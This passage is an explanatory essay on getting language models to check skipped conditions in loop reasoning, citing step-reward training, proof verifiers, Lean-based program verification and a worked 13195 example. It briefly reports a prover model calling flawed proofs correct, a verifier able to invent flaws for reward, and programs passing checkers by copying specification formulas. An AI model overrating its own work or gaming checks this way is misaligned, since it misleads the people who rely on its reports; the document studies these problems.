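The experiment compared a trained 7-billion-parameter model with versions rewarded only for final answers. In the table, "worked examples" means that the model first learned from correct reasoning written by a stronger model.

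| Training | Final output | Variable values | Execution path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 60.3% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Final-answer rewards | 77.3% | 65.1% | 50.4% |
| Worked examples, then final-answer rewards | 82.3% | 67.2% | 51.4% |
| Worked examples, then step rewards | 83.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to skipped checks because guards determine the path. Training on answers raised output accuracy by 22 points but barely improved path prediction. Step rewards improved path prediction by another 21.6 points, while output accuracy rose by less than one point. A model can evidently get much better at predicting results with little improvement in following branches. But the test explicitly required the model to predict the path, so it doesn't show whether the model evaluates guards unprompted.

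Sampling could also miss the important steps in a long run. Ten passes chosen at random from the countdown on 13195 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the ten composite divisors. Nearly all the questions would be about numbers that fail the easy divisibility test.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, had another model insert print statements into programs, then trained a 7B model to predict each printed value before giving its answer. Part of the training signal for each value was

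correct (1 or 0) × (1 + share of later values that are correct),

so a correct step counted for more when it led to other correct steps. With rewards for final answers alone, a similar model got 84.5% of the answers right but only 66.3% of the intermediate values. With step rewards, the figures were 91.6% and 80.7%.

The method would do little for the countdown. To keep traces short, the researchers ruled out print statements inside loops, and the countdown's only `return` is inside its loop. Even if they made an exception, the program would print just one value, and for programs like that they trained the model on the final answer alone.

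The improvement also depended on the print statements. When the researchers removed them and asked for the answer directly, average CRUXEval accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, below the 86.0% scored by an earlier model trained on final answers. The step rewards therefore seem to have taught the model to use the print statements well, but there is little sign that they taught it a habit that persists without them.

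### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Mathematics usually has no program run to compare with. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a verifier to grade proofs. It gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap. Another grader checks whether the flaws the verifier reports are real, because otherwise the verifier could earn full marks by giving the right score and inventing flaws to justify it.

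The model that writes the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore had it add a graded assessment to each proof, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the assessment.

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. If the assessment is otherwise perfect, the formula gives these rewards:

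| Proof | Model's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gap | Minor gap | 0.62 |
| Minor gap | Complete | 0.50 at most |
| Fatal gap | Fatal gap | 0.24 |
| Fatal gap | Complete | 0 |

Under this scheme, an answer that skips a check earns a lower reward if the verifier detects the omission, even if the conclusion is true. The penalty is smaller if the answer acknowledges the gap, and the reward is highest if the answer includes the check.

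The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with experts checking the proofs. It needed a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, producing 64 assessments of each proof, and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained without the reward for self-assessment, so that reward's contribution is unknown.

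In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to verify their own answers solved maths problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better. But Long and colleagues could suppress many rechecks with little loss of accuracy, so more self-checking isn't always useful. Rewarding models for finding real gaps is more promising than rewarding them for checking more often.

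### How a proof checker rejects an unjustified exit

A proof checker leaves no room for habit. It accepts a conclusion only when every step has a proof, as in the Lean proof of `largestPrimeFactor`. The countdown shows how this exposes a missing test. Written as a `while` loop for a composite number n, it looks like this:

```
i = n - 1
while not (n % i == 0 and is_prime(i)):
    i = i - 1
return i
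```

The standard rule for such loops, from a system called Hoare logic, is that when the loop ends, its invariant is still true and its condition is false. The countdown's invariant is that no prime factor of n is greater than `i`. When the loop ends, `i` also divides n and is prime, so it is the largest prime factor.

Now suppose that the programmer shortens the condition to `while n % i != 0`:

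| What needs a proof | With both tests | Without `is_prime` |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | Yes, because n is composite | Yes |
| Each pass keeps it true | Yes | Yes |
| The loop ends | Yes | Yes |
| At the end, `i` is the largest prime factor | Yes | No |

Three of the four proofs still work, but the last can no longer rely on `i` being prime. For 13195, the number 2639 satisfies every condition the shorter loop guarantees when it ends. The claim is false, so it has no valid proof, however plausible the explanation sounds.

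Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, built a system that divides this work between language models and provers:

1. A specification states what the program must achieve.
2. A language model writes the program and its invariants.
3. A tool called Velvet turns them into a list of statements that need proofs.
4. An automatic solver proves the routine ones.
5. Language models write Lean proofs for the rest. If a statement looks unprovable, they can change the program or the invariants.

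Claude Opus 4.5 got the best results, working through this process as a single agent with 16 independent attempts of up to 32 turns each. It solved 74.1% of the tasks in the Verina benchmark and 62.1% in the Clever-Loom benchmark. The Verina figure includes a few tasks where models proved that no program could meet the specification. A version with cooperating agents verified the sorting algorithm heapsort, but it needed 357 agents, and people had first split the algorithm into three parts and specified each one.

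Some programs passed the proof checker without doing the intended work, by calling a ready-made function or copying a formula from the specification. In one test with GPT-5, the success rate fell from 75.1% to 51.9% after another model screened out such solutions. The proofs were valid, but the specifications didn't cover how the program should reach its result.

A specification can also omit the property that matters. For the largest prime factor of n, it needs to require that the result divides n, that the result is prime, and that no prime factor of n is larger. Without the second requirement, the checker would certify the loop that lacks `is_prime`, because 2639 meets the other two. Without the third, a program that returns 5 would pass. In WybeCoder, people still write the specifications.

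The same gap affects checks on explanations of code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a method that translates a model's claims into formal statements and compares them with what the code does. Someone still has to state which property to prove, and the paper treats automating that step as a separate problem.

### Comparing the work with known results

Padhi solved five combinatorics problems with Claude between June and August 2026. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical background was one university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the code and decided how to test the results.

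The most damaging episodes involved a delayed check. A sign error spoiled two days of output before someone noticed that the results were off by exactly twice a known term. In another case, a rounding error filled a table with noise, and the program reported that no solution existed, which looked just like a real negative result. According to Padhi, every error was found through comparison with an independently known quantity, and none through reading.

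Three kinds of check were especially useful:

- Known answers. Claude had produced a chain of five steps, each checked only against the one before. A script of about twenty lines then compared the whole chain with seven known values, and all seven matched.
- Negative controls. Padhi ran a version that ought to fail alongside the real one, to make sure that a success meant something.
- Conditions for failure. Padhi asked Claude to state what would prove each new approach wrong. When it couldn't, the approach was almost always an earlier one in different words.

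This is one person's account, with no comparison project, and it can include only errors that somebody found. An error that no known value exposed would still be in the results. But the negative control is easy to apply to the countdown. Removing `is_prime` changes the result for 13195 but not for 15, so only 13195 is a useful test.

### How to check an argument about a loop

Suppose a model writes, "No number from 13194 down to 2640 divides 13195, but 2639 does. So the largest prime factor is 2639." A reader can check the argument as follows:

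1. Split the conclusion into separate claims. Here there are three: 2639 divides 13195, 2639 is prime, and no prime factor of 13195 is larger.
2. Find the condition that ends the loop. The countdown stops only when `n % i == 0` and `is_prime(i)` are both true. The argument mentions only divisibility.
3. Look for the support for each claim. The multiplication 5 × 2639 = 13195 confirms divisibility, and no prime factor is larger because 2, 3 and 4 don't divide 13195. Nothing supports the claim that 2639 is prime.
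4. Do the missing test, even if the result seems obvious. Dividing 2639 by 7 gives exactly 377, so 2639 is not prime.
5. Resume the loop and apply the full condition at every later divisor. The next is 1885, which is divisible by 5. The first divisor to pass both tests is 29.
6. If the claim covers all inputs, remove each test in turn and look for an input where the result changes. Run the program on those inputs, then ask for an invariant that implies the conclusion when the loop ends.

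The reader can follow the first three steps without knowing the right answer. These steps reveal the same gap in the trace for 15, and dividing 5 by 2 is enough to fill it.
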